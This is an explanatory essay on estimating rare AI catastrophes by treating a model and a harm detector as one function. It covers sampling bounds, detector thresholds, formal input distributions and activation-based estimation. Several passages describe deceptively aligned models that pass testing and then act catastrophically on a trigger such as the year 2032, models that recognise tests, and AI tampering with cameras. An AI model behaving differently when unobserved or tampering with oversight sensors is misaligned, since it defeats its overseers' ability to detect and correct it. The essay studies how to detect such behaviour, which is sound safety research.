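# Defining rare AI catastrophes by running a harm detector on a model's outputs

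## Why estimating a rare failure begins with defining it

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that estimates how often very unlikely events happen, such as an airliner crashing or a factory producing a faulty part. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems, mostly to language models. These are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The researchers want to know how often such a system will do something disastrous when the disaster is so unlikely that ordinary testing would probably never reveal it.

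*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts with a model, a distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the model's outputs. The task is to estimate the probability that an output has the property, even when that probability is too small for random testing to detect. ARC works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has put most of its effort into the estimation. Choosing the property is a separate problem, and a poor choice makes even an accurate estimate less useful.

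The *policy*, written M, is the AI system under study, treated as a function that takes an input x, such as a question or a project description, and returns an output M(x). The *input distribution*, D, is the stated rule by which a tester draws inputs, for instance "pick a conversation at random from last month's traffic". Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, pointed out that one can still treat the model as a function by counting the random bits as part of the input. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead separate the chance in drawing inputs from the chance in choosing words, holding the input fixed and studying only the latter.

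The policies in question are *neural networks*, long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings until its outputs do well on examples. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its *activations*, and anyone with access to the network's internals can read them. A *classifier* is a program, often a neural network, that sorts its inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. It typically computes a number for each input and compares it with a *threshold* to choose a category. A spam filter might label a message as spam if its number is above 0.9, and changing that threshold can change how the same message is classified.

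### What a clean test record can show

Naive sampling estimates a failure rate by drawing n inputs at random from D, running the policy on each, and counting the failures. This method is inadequate when it finds no failures.

Surgeons faced this problem long before AI researchers did. During the boom in keyhole surgery, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a series of operations without a death does not show that the operation is never fatal. They recommended a formula that they credit to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/n, provided n is above about 30.

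If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is one in twenty when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The tester can rule out higher rates at 95% confidence, because they would make a clean record even less likely, but can't rule out lower ones.

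A million clean runs therefore put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate, but they do little to distinguish between rates below that bound. Suppose one policy fails once in 10 million inputs and another once in a trillion. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through a million test runs without a failure, and the second almost always does, so a clean record favours the safer policy by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. Over a billion uses, however, the first policy would fail about a hundred times, while the second would have about one chance in a thousand of failing even once.

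More testing can lower the bound, but getting it down to one in 10 million takes 30 million runs without a failure. Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it, because the random scatter in a count of k failures is about √k, so a tester who wants 10% precision has to see about a hundred failures. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a method for reaching rare failures with less testing, estimates that measuring a rate near one in 100,000 to that precision takes about 10 million runs. By the same reasoning, a rate of one in a billion would need about 100 billion runs.

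Even very large tests run into this limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes the openings of real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detectable rate of about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is a little under 10%.

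All this arithmetic also assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from D, and it guarantees nothing about any other distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by an explicit mathematical recipe. They caution that the resulting probabilities are reference measurements under that recipe, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

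### Why such small rates matter

A failure rate below one in a million, which would be low enough for most products, may be too high for AI systems, partly because they are used so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. If each query independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some behaviour, a day with a billion queries has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and over a few weeks it becomes close to certain. This wouldn't matter for a rude reply, but it is serious when a single occurrence is too many. ARC argues that in such cases training cannot be relied on to make the probability low enough, because the model will meet far more inputs in deployment than in training.

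Inputs also change after training. A user may write a jailbreak, a prompt built to bypass a model's safety training. Or the model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one on the training examples but differs from it on other inputs, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) names both as ways catastrophic failures can become much more common than they were in training. Hilton calls this kind of shift the main reason for caring about tiny probabilities.

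A member of Hilton's audience asked why the failure rate on an ordinary distribution should tell anyone about the rate on a hostile one. Hilton replied that any method that trains a model against difficult inputs has the same problem, since somebody has to come up with plausible situations. With low probability estimation, he said, nobody has to get the situation exactly right. For example, a tester who cannot forge a convincing newspaper from the future can randomise details such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the forgeries happens to convince the model. The tester can then estimate the rate of a failure that occurs only on that share.

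I find no full answer to the objection there, and ARC does not claim one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that estimates on a fixed distribution might give very little information about how a system behaves in practice. For instance, a system could wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually, and no tester could produce that input in advance.

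That example belongs to the case that worries ARC most. A *deceptively aligned* system is malign but pretends to be benign during training and testing. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. The model behaves exactly as its makers want until that check succeeds, then does something else entirely.

ARC argues that measuring tiny failure rates could help distinguish a deceptive system from a benign one. However good a deceptive system is at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for the real thing occasionally and act badly. A benign system would cause a catastrophe only by accident, which would hardly ever happen because a catastrophic plan is complicated. The deceptive system should therefore have a higher failure rate on test inputs, even if both rates are far too low to detect by counting failures. For example, the deceptive system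 might fail once in 10 million inputs and the benign one once in a trillion, and a million clean runs could not reveal the difference. The argument fails if the deceptive system never mistakes a test for the real thing.

To see how easily a current model can recognise a test, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each category of traditional evaluation as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. This result makes it hard to assume that a model cannot tell the difference, but it is not evidence that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

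A system would not need that ability to get through training. ARC adds in a footnote that an AI typically spends more time deployed than in training, so a system with a small constant chance of acting catastrophically could get through training and still do so in deployment. If that chance is one in 100 million per input, the system has about a 1% chance of acting catastrophically during a million training inputs, but is almost certain to do so at least once over a billion inputs in deployment.

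### From a word to an event

So far, "failure" has meant something everyone would recognise. Estimating its probability requires a more precise definition, because probabilities are assigned to events, and an event must be either true or false of each output. Yang and colleagues write the event as an indicator, a function that returns 1 if the event is true of the output and 0 if it is not. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make "defining the rare events to be studied" the first stage of their analysis, before any estimation. Hilton also told his audience that solving the mathematical problem would still leave open how to define the catastrophe.

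The estimated probability of a failure depends on how the failure is defined. Jones and colleagues wanted the probability that a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and they used several stand-ins for "useful instructions". One was the probability that the model writes a particular harmful sentence. Another was the probability of a single informative keyword, given the words that come before it in the sentence. For a third, they sampled whole answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The keyword is more likely to appear than the full sentence, so it gives higher probabilities, and a search for it would also count an answer that mentions the substance only to warn against it. Each stand-in is a definite event, but they are different events, and none is quite the one the researchers cared about.

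"Catastrophe" describes an event less precisely than "useful instructions" does. ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic "if it must never occur in the real world". In ARC's usage, destroying all life on Earth would be a catastrophe, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would only be undesirable. ARC's working example is an AI engineering assistant that should never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

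The distinction here is between harms that people will tolerate at some low rate and harms that they will not tolerate at all. Societies allow cars on the road knowing that some will hit pedestrians, and they try to bring the number down, but nobody would accept any rate of extinction. For a harm that must never happen, the acceptable rate per use has to be far below one divided by the number of uses.

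However, the definition is little help in judging a particular output. An engineer reading a long plan for a chemical plant cannot tell whether the plan is catastrophic by reflecting on the words "must never occur". The definition concerns what happens in the world, but the policy produces text, so someone or something has to judge what would follow if people acted on that text. Reasonable people would also draw the line in different places for harms between the pedestrian and the end of all life, such as a regional blackout.

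There are four ways to define a catastrophe as an event whose probability can be estimated. ARC uses a neural *detector*, a second network C that reads the model's output M(x) and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is then the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. A human judge can also read the output and decide whether it is catastrophic. A formal specification is a rule in logic or code, written in advance, such as a check on whether a confidential file has left a server. A severity score is a number for how bad the output is, and the event occurs when the score exceeds a threshold. Eshra and colleagues use reply length as the score to study very long replies that use a lot of computing power.

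The choice of harm detector can matter even when the detectors mostly agree. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a set of safety tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), uses both a language model judge and written rules to detect harm. The two rarely disagree, but when they do, the judge has typically rated a run safe even though the rules detected an unsafe change, such as a leaked document.

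## How the policy and the detector become one function

ARC joins the detector to the end of the policy and treats the pair as a single function. An input x drawn from D goes through the policy to give M(x), and the detector turns that into a verdict C(M(x)) of 1 or 0. The number to estimate is the probability of a 1:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for a random x from D.

An output is *flagged* if the detector returns 1 for it, so this number is the *flag probability*. For ARC's engineering assistant, x is a project description and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests.

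Mathematicians write "apply M, then C" as C∘M. M takes inputs to outputs and C takes outputs to 0 or 1, so C∘M takes inputs to 0 or 1. It equals 1 on exactly those inputs that lead to a flagged output, which the Alignment Research Center calls catastrophic inputs. The probability of a flagged output is therefore the probability that D assigns to catastrophic inputs. Because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* can describe the same goal as estimating the expectation of C(M(x)).

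If M and C are both neural networks, C∘M is a longer neural network. With a language model, though, M stands for many passes through the same network, one per token, with a token chosen after each pass, and C runs only after the text is complete. This difference matters for estimation methods that follow a calculation through the network layer by layer.

The detector can be very simple. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models that read a string of tokens and output a single token. Their C checks whether that token is a particular target, t, which requires no judgment. The model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit, so C(M(x)) = 1 exactly when that token is t. A catastrophe detector also maps an output to 0 or 1, but its check is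 far more complicated.

ARC assumes that the makers of M have the resources to use C while they train M, but not to check all of M's outputs afterwards. The probability of a flag therefore has to serve as evidence about outputs that no detector will check. If the makers could run a good detector on every output, they might prefer to block whatever it flagged, and the probability would matter less. ARC adds that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. For instance, if a system is running a chemical plant during an emergency, doing nothing may be as bad as doing the wrong thing.

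### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose the input x is three bits, each independently 1 with probability 0.01. The policy adds them up, so M(x) is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose also that large sums are harmful, but two testers disagree about how large a sum must be to count as harmful. One tester's detector flags only a sum of 3, and the other's flags a sum of 2 or more.

| Sum M(x) | Inputs that give it | Probability | Verdict, threshold 3 | Verdict, threshold 2 |
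|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.970299 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 0.029403 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0.000297 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 111 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 3, C∘M is "all three bits are 1", and the flag probability is 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶. With a threshold of 2, C∘M is "most of the bits are 1", and the flag probability is 2.98 × 10⁻⁴, about 300 times higher. The policy is the same adding machine in both cases, and both numbers are correct. We could not learn which one is its real failure rate by studying the machine further, because the testers disagree about what a failure is.

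The distribution matters as much. If the three bits were always copies of one another, each would still be 1 with probability 0.01, but their sum would be 3 with probability 0.01, 10,000 times the original probability. A tester who checked only how often each bit was 1 would not detect the change.

A neural detector usually has a threshold too, which it applies to the *detector score*, a number it computes for each output. Lowering the threshold can only add to the set of flagged outputs, so the flag probability rises or stays the same. Retraining the detector changes the scores, which can move the flag probability in either direction. To interpret a claim that a policy has a flag probability of one in a million, readers therefore need to know the detector version and the threshold. Two companies could report 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the same policy because they used different detector versions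 or thresholds.

### What a tester has to fix

The policy also has settings that affect how often the detector flags an output. One is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a language model favours the tokens with the highest logits. At a temperature T above 0, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(logit/T). Suppose only two tokens can begin an answer, with logits of 5 and 3, and the detector flags any answer that begins with the lower-scoring one. The model picks that token about 12% of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.8% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so it never picks the flagged one. Changing the temperature therefore changes the policy, even though the weights (the numerical values that training produced) stay the same.

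The maximum length of the output is another such setting. A plan that becomes dangerous on its tenth page gets a 0 if the limit cuts it off after the fifth. Without a limit, M might never finish writing on some inputs, and C would have no output to check. A developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see, are also part of the policy, since changing them changes what the model writes.

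The tester has to fix the detector's weights and threshold and, if the detector is a language model, its temperature and the exact wording of its instructions. The same network is a different detector when its instructions ask "Could this action cause large-scale harm?" instead of "Would this action cause large-scale harm?"

The tester must also decide what the detector receives. In the formula, C receives only the output, which isn't always enough. "Yes, go ahead" is a harmless reply to someone who wants to bake a cake but a disastrous one to someone who wants to disable a reactor's cooling. ARC acknowledges in a footnote that it might be hard to tell whether M(x) is catastrophic without x, and says C could be given x as well. It omits x only to keep the notation short. With x included, the verdict is C(x, M(x)), which is still a single function from inputs to 0 or 1.

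The information the detector receives limits the events it can define. Suppose that in the adding example a sum of 2 or more is harmful only if the first bit is 1. The harmful inputs are then 101, 110 and 111, with a total probability of 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. A detector that receives only the sum can't identify these inputs, because 011 and 101 both add up to 2, so it must flag both or neither.

### Where the randomness goes

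With all of this fixed and the temperature at 0, the policy and the detector are both deterministic, so the only randomness is in drawing x from D. The flag probability is then the probability that x is a catastrophic input. Wu and Hilton work in this setting.

But deployed language models usually sample their words. Hilton's trick is to count the random bits, called the *seed* r, as part of the input. The output is then M(x, r), and the flag probability is the probability that C(M(x, r)) = 1 when both x and r are random.

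One can also hold the query x fixed and vary only the seed, as Yang and colleagues do. The policy's answer to x is then flagged with some probability q(x). The overall flag probability is the average of q(x) over D, but q(x) for a single query can be very different from that average.

The question "how often does the adding machine fail?" has several correct answers, depending on how it is read. Suppose the machine has a fault that adds an extra 1 with probability 0.001, and the detector flags a sum of 3 or more. On the input 000, the probability of a flag is 0, because even with the fault the sum is only 1. On 110 it is 0.001, and on 111 it is 1. Averaged over D, it is 10⁻⁶ + 0.000297 × 0.001, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

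The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across inputs. Suppose one policy always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every input. Both have a flag probability of 10⁻⁶. Someone who asks the same ordinary question a thousand times will never see the first policy fail, but has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the second fail. Someone who knows the first policy's trigger can make it fail whenever they like. Hilton's model that waits for 2032 is like the first policy. It fails reliably on a few inputs, so a tester who runs one ordinary query many times would learn nothing about the failure.

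The detector may also be random. If it is a language model that writes out its reasoning at a temperature above 0, it might flag the same output on three readings out of ten. The tester can set its temperature to 0, take a majority vote over many readings, or treat the detector's random numbers as another seed. This output contributes 0.3 of a flag to the average if the random numbers are treated as a seed, but would probably contribute nothing under a majority vote.

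### Making a vague notion computable

ARC's formal statement of the problem requires C to be a "computable boolean property", meaning that a program can determine whether it is true or false. Wu and Hilton argue that this rules out fewer of the things people care about than it seems to, and their example is the event "M writes buggy code".

To formalise this event, they suggest giving M's output to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with the question "Does this code contain any bugs? Let's think step by step." The event occurs if GPT-4 ends its reply with YES. Programmers can argue about whether code is buggy when it is merely slow, or when it crashes on an empty list it will never receive. The procedure replaces that question with one that has a definite answer, which anyone with the same copy of GPT-4 can check, without settling the original argument.

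The definition is still incomplete. It does not specify which version of GPT-4 to use, and versions may disagree about a given piece of code. It also does not specify the temperature, the maximum length of the reply, or whether "Yes." counts as YES. None of these is hard to specify, but each affects the probability. A difference that changes one verdict in 10,000 would affect 100 times as many outputs as an event that happens once in a million.

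In this example, GPT-4 also receives only the code, not the request that produced it. If someone asks for a list in descending order and M writes a bug-free program that sorts in ascending order, GPT-4 cannot detect the mistake. Including the request in the question to GPT-4 would fix this, but it would also define a slightly different event.

Using GPT-4 as the detector also creates a practical problem, because OpenAI runs it on its own computers and has not published the weights. If OpenAI withdrew the version used, the event would still be well defined, but nobody outside the company could check whether a new output belonged to it. Anyone who wants to be sure of being able to keep checking new outputs needs a copy of the detector.

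A tester could define "large-scale harm" the same way as "buggy code", by choosing a network, writing the question, and counting the outputs that get a YES. Whether those answers are correct is a separate question, and it is much harder to settle for harm than for bugs. The tester can often run a program to see whether it works, but can't carry out a plan to see whether it ends in disaster.

### Making the inputs formal too

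M and C are formal objects, but D may not be. For example, no one can write down the distribution of questions people will ask next year.

ARC wants D to be broader than any finite list of known inputs, because such a list may contain no catastrophic inputs, and D should give them some positive probability, even a minute one. A tester could easily make D formal by drawing at random from a list of ten million logged conversations. The flag probability would then be the share of the list that produces a flag, which the tester could compute exactly by running all ten million conversations. If the list contained no catastrophic input, the answer would be zero, however dangerous the policy was on conversations just outside the list.

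At the opposite extreme, one could draw every token uniformly at random. This distribution covers every possible input up to a given length, including any catastrophic ones, but nearly everything it produces is gibberish. ARC says that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution may be highly unrealistic, and may be only a small fraction of those likely to come up in practice. The distributions Wu and Hilton tested are closer to this extreme. They draw each token independently, so their "English" inputs are strings of English words in no particular order.

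The remedy they propose is to let a separate generative model supply the inputs. A *generative model* is a network that turns random noise into realistic examples of something, such as photographs or emails. Call it G, and feed it a list z of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. G turns z into an input, M turns the input into an output, and C turns the output into a verdict. The target becomes

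Pr[C(M(G(z))) = 1], for Gaussian noise z.

If M samples its words, the seed r is an input alongside z. The definition is now entirely mathematical. It consists of the weights of the three networks, the settings described above and the formula for the bell curve, with no reference to users, harm or the world. On a computer, the noise is a string of k random bits, so the flag probability is the number of strings that lead to a flag, divided by 2ᵏ.

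ARC similarly suggests treating the *red team*, the people who attack a model in testing, as a process for producing inputs, and so as a distribution. This differs from the usual view of a red team as a search that fails if it finds no bad input. For example, if the team uses another AI system to rewrite ordinary prompts into suspicious ones, that system is already a function from random noise to inputs. The flag probability is then the chance that the team's next attempt will succeed, which may be positive even if every attempt so far has failed.

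A probability can be well defined but infeasible to compute. ARC illustrates this with formulas made of conditions on true-or-false variables. One example has five variables, and so 32 possible settings, and three conditions. Each condition rules out four settings, and no setting breaks two conditions, so 20 remain and a random setting satisfies the formula with probability 5/8. With 300 variables there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and computer scientists widely believe that even a rough count is infeasible in general for formulas of this kind. ARC therefore hopes for estimates good enough to expose a policy that sometimes deliberately acts catastrophically, rather than a method that is accurate on every composed function.

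### The contrast with an informal target

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) values this definiteness because its earlier work lacked it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it has worked out internally, even when nothing visible to its users shows it. The standard example is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a system that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The goal is to separate cases where it predicts that the diamond will "actually" stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras or swap in a fake.

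A program can check the camera images, but nobody has written one that checks whether the diamond is actually there, since any such program would have to rely on sensors, and a clever enough thief could fool those too. Researchers working on the problem therefore lack an agreed test of success. The Alignment Research Center contrasts this with estimating tail risk (the probability of rare, very bad outcomes), where the target is "mathematically well-defined". Once somebody has supplied C, the accuracy of an estimate of the flag probability doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of C, so two people with different ideas of harm can agree on which of two estimates is closer.

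Combining the policy and the detector into one function makes the estimation problem cleaner, but the choice of detector, C, still has to capture the informal concept of a catastrophe. A detector that looked only at the cameras would give a well-defined flag probability but miss every successful theft.

ARC nevertheless thinks that estimation could help with the vault. It grants that nobody will have a perfect detector for tampering, but even a skilled thief, or an AI system that tampers with the cameras itself, might get caught once in a trillion attempts. If a method could estimate probabilities that small, developers could train the system to reduce the probability of *detectable* tampering, and perhaps end up with a system that protects the cameras, without ever having seen a sophisticated attack. This requires the detector to have some chance, however slight, of catching each kind of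 tampering. If it never catches a particular kind, the flag probability for that kind is already zero, so training can't reduce it.

### How much the formality is worth

People who have worked on ARC's research disagree about how much this formalisation achieves. The most basic doubt concerns policies that use the outside world. When a model answers a question from its own weights, its answer is a function of the question and a seed. If it searches the web first, its answer also depends on what is online that day, which M does not include. The same is true of a model that emails a supplier and waits for the reply.

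A calculator or a Python interpreter (a program that runs code) is itself a computation, so M can include it and still be a function. One could replace the web and people with further networks that write plausible search results and replies. M would then be a function again, but the flag probability would describe the policy's behaviour in an imitation of the world. If the dangerous behaviour depends on something the imitation gets wrong, such as how easily a supplier can be persuaded to ship a restricted chemical, the flag probability will also be wrong, and the error will not be visible in the mathematics.

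The detector can raise the same problem. ARC pictures C as a weaker but trusted AI system that spends a long time on each output. It might question M about parts of its plan and run experiments to test M's claims. A function can include the questioning, because C can contain a copy of M, but it can include a laboratory experiment only as a simulation. So a more thorough detector may be harder to write down as a network with fixed weights.

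Another objection concerns the generative model, G. Its makers had to train it on real data, so the untidy facts about what people write are still present in its weights. ARC's methods are meant to work by analysing the networks' internals, so a method that analyses the whole chain has to deal with G too, including a great many facts that have no bearing on whether M is dangerous. Developers could analyse G during its training as well, if doing so adds only a little computation, but the method would then have to work on a network trained on real data, which is the difficulty that the formal distribution was supposed to avoid.

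It is also unclear how a formal definition of catastrophe would help at the start of training. ARC wants to monitor a model throughout training and record structure as it appears. But language models spend much of their training learning to predict the next token in ordinary text. At that stage, a catastrophe detector has no actions to evaluate, so the event C(M(x)) = 1 offers little guidance on which structure to look for.

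The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current answer is to give up on making the inputs fully formal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, concedes that someone has to count how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, because nobody can work it out by analysis. It argues that counting is safe because training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in this way. Researchers can therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they don't also rely on samples to learn about the model.

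In the account's simple example, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve whose width is known but whose centre is not. A tester with T samples could run the model on each one and average the results, or use the samples only to estimate the centre and then calculate the model's average over the fitted curve. The expected squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the second method's error is smaller.

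The advantage is much larger for a rare event. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a true centre of 0, and C∘M returns 1 whenever the input is above 5. The flag probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 direct runs would almost certainly produce no flags. But the same 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the centre to within about 0.03, and therefore the flag probability to within roughly 20%.

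That accuracy comes from assuming that the inputs follow a bell curve all the way out to 5, where the tester has no data. If unusual inputs are more common than the curve implies, the estimate could be far too low, and 1,000 ordinary samples wouldn't reveal the error. According to the account, the approach probably needs some prior assumption of this kind about the inputs. Nobody knows which assumption would be right for real conversations.

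ARC now explicitly aims to separate the environment from the model. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement by the organisation's returning executive director, treats "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery" as different tasks. Separating them in models trained on real data is among ARC's most ambitious goals, and he estimates about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI systems make ARC's own work obsolete. He also gives the fully formal example of predicting how often GPT-5.6 correctly answers mathematics problems generated at random from a simple distribution. Running the model easily gives the rate, but nobody can yet predict it by analysing how the model works.

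This example involves no web or human user, and a program can mark the answers, so none of the objections about formality apply, yet the problem is still unsolved. An estimator that fails here is unlikely to cope with a model that browses the web, but success here would not answer those objections. ARC's researcher says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although in recent months the subject has become a series of definite technical questions. He also says that ARC needs a well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, to score a model's outputs or perhaps states of the world, and he considers the choice of that function the most neglected part of the agenda.

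## What a neural detector gives to methods that read activations

The flag probability is well defined for any computable detector, including a short handwritten rule. ARC nevertheless assumes that C is a neural network, because it hopes to estimate the probability by analysing the policy and the detector together. C∘M is then one long network, so a method for analysing networks can work through it from the input to the detector's verdict without anyone having to find a catastrophic input.

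Hilton described what such a method might find in the model that waits for 2032. Suppose three of the model's neurons (single units in a layer) each respond to a different clue about the date, such as the president's name. A tester who studies the weights might see that the model misbehaves if all three are active at once, without knowing what text would activate any of them. The tester could then estimate how often all three are active together.

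### Following a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes C∘M as a chain of n functions, f₀ to fₙ₋₁. Each function is one layer, typically weighted sums followed by a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is x₀, each layer computes the next set of activations, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and the final result, xₙ, is the detector's verdict. The method treats the boundary between the policy and the detector like any other boundary between layers.

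When the input is random, so are the activations at every layer. Their true distribution is usually too complicated to write down, so the analyst chooses a simpler class of distributions for each layer and a rule for getting from one layer's distribution to the next. The analyst starts with the input distribution, P₀ = D, and applies the rule layer by layer to get P₁ through Pₙ. The estimate of the flag probability is the probability that Pₙ assigns to 1.

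In the simplest useful version, every Pᵢ is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its parameters are the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. At each layer, the analyst calculates the mean and covariance of the layer's output and uses the Gaussian with those values as the next model. No other Gaussian is closer to the real output in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. This Gaussian is still an approximation, because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian.

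A Gaussian approximation can greatly underestimate the probability of a flag, as a small example shows. Suppose two inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy applies a ReLU to each, and the detector adds the results and flags a sum above 5. Each ReLU output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the sum has a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of 0.826. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a flag probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than 1,000 times higher.

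The mean and standard deviation in this calculation are exactly right, but the Gaussian has the wrong shape. It is symmetric, while the sum can't go below 0 and has a long upper tail, and the flag depends only on the tail. Hilton's team had the same problem with real language models, where a Gaussian did not capture the tails of the logits.

ARC also suggested building the distributions from *features*, directions in the activations that may correspond to meaningful properties of the input. Each feature is active to a random degree, independently of the others, and the activations are their sum. Researchers usually learn features by training a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, on samples. If catastrophes are rare, the samples will probably contain none, so the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter. ARC's version instead calculates each layer's features from the distribution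 at the previous layer.

This removes the need for samples, but the fit is still an average over inputs, so it favours features that describe typical behaviour. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might help a lot in predicting whether an output is catastrophic but be almost useless for describing ordinary activations, so the fitting could easily leave it out. ARC left the choice of a better measure of fit open.

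### Twenty features at once

ARC illustrates the potential of this kind of analysis with a detector that represents each suggested action as a point in space and flags it only if it is "too large" in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose that, for each direction, an analyst finds a feature of the policy that makes the action large in that direction, and that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That is too small to measure by testing, but measuring each of the 20 factors takes only a few thousand runs.

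*Competing with sampling* gives a smaller example, in which the detector returns 1 only if the output meets three conditions, each of which is met one time in a million. The Alignment Research Center estimates that about three million runs are enough to measure the three rates and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling the event itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Both calculations rely on independence, which can fail for very simple reasons. When three fair coins are flipped, coins 1 and 2 are both heads a quarter of the time, and so are coins 2 and 3. Multiplying gives a 1/16 chance that all three are heads, but the correct chance is 1/8, because coin 2 belongs to both pairs.

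With 20 features, the error can be enormous. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that activates all 20 at once, and the features are independent on all other inputs. Each feature is still active about one time in 100, and each pair about one time in 10,000, so an analyst who checked only single features and pairs would notice nothing odd. But the flag probability is now about 10⁻⁹, which is 10³¹ times the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ that assumes independence.

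A reader of ARC's proposal described a more sinister version of the problem, in which a model plans to misbehave once somebody factors a certain very large number, and runs several checks to confirm the news. If the news is genuine, all the checks pass together. Each added check therefore lowers an estimate that multiplies their separate probabilities, but doesn't make genuine news less likely. The reader also pointed out that assuming independence can exaggerate a risk. A model might be willing to write fake weapon instructions for a science fiction story but never real ones, and an analyst who missed that connection would report a danger that didn't exist.

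ARC starts by assuming independence and revises that assumption wherever the network's structure shows a connection. Since ARC mainly wants to expose deliberate catastrophes, an estimate that is too high by a factor of 1,000 might still be useful. An estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for something that happens once in a billion inputs would not be useful, because it would look like proof of safety.

### When the policy and the detector compute the same thing

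A detector that checks the policy's work will often repeat calculations the policy has already done. Methods that model a network one layer at a time handle this repetition badly, as another of ARC's examples shows. Let h be a function that returns 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer of a network computes y = h(x) and passes on both x and y. The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the result equals y. The two are always equal, so the network returns 1 on every input.

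The layer-by-layer method gives 0.5. Its model of the first layer's output can record that y is 1 half the time, but the link between y and x is too complicated for any simple class of distributions to represent. At the second layer, the method therefore treats h(x) and y as independent coin flips, which agree half the time.

With one shared calculation, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1, and the error grows with the number of shared calculations. If the policy computes 20 such functions, and the detector recomputes them and flags the output when all 20 match, the true flag probability is still 1, but the estimate is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

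The method can also produce false alarms. Suppose a policy calculates whether a chemical reaction would explode, and suggests the reaction only if it wouldn't. The detector does the same calculation and flags any suggested reaction that would explode. The probability of a flag is 0, because the policy's calculation rules out every reaction the detector would flag. But if half of all reactions are explosive and the method treats the two calculations as independent, it will multiply a 0.5 chance that the policy suggests a reaction by a 0.5 chance that the reaction is explosive, and estimate the probability as 0.25.

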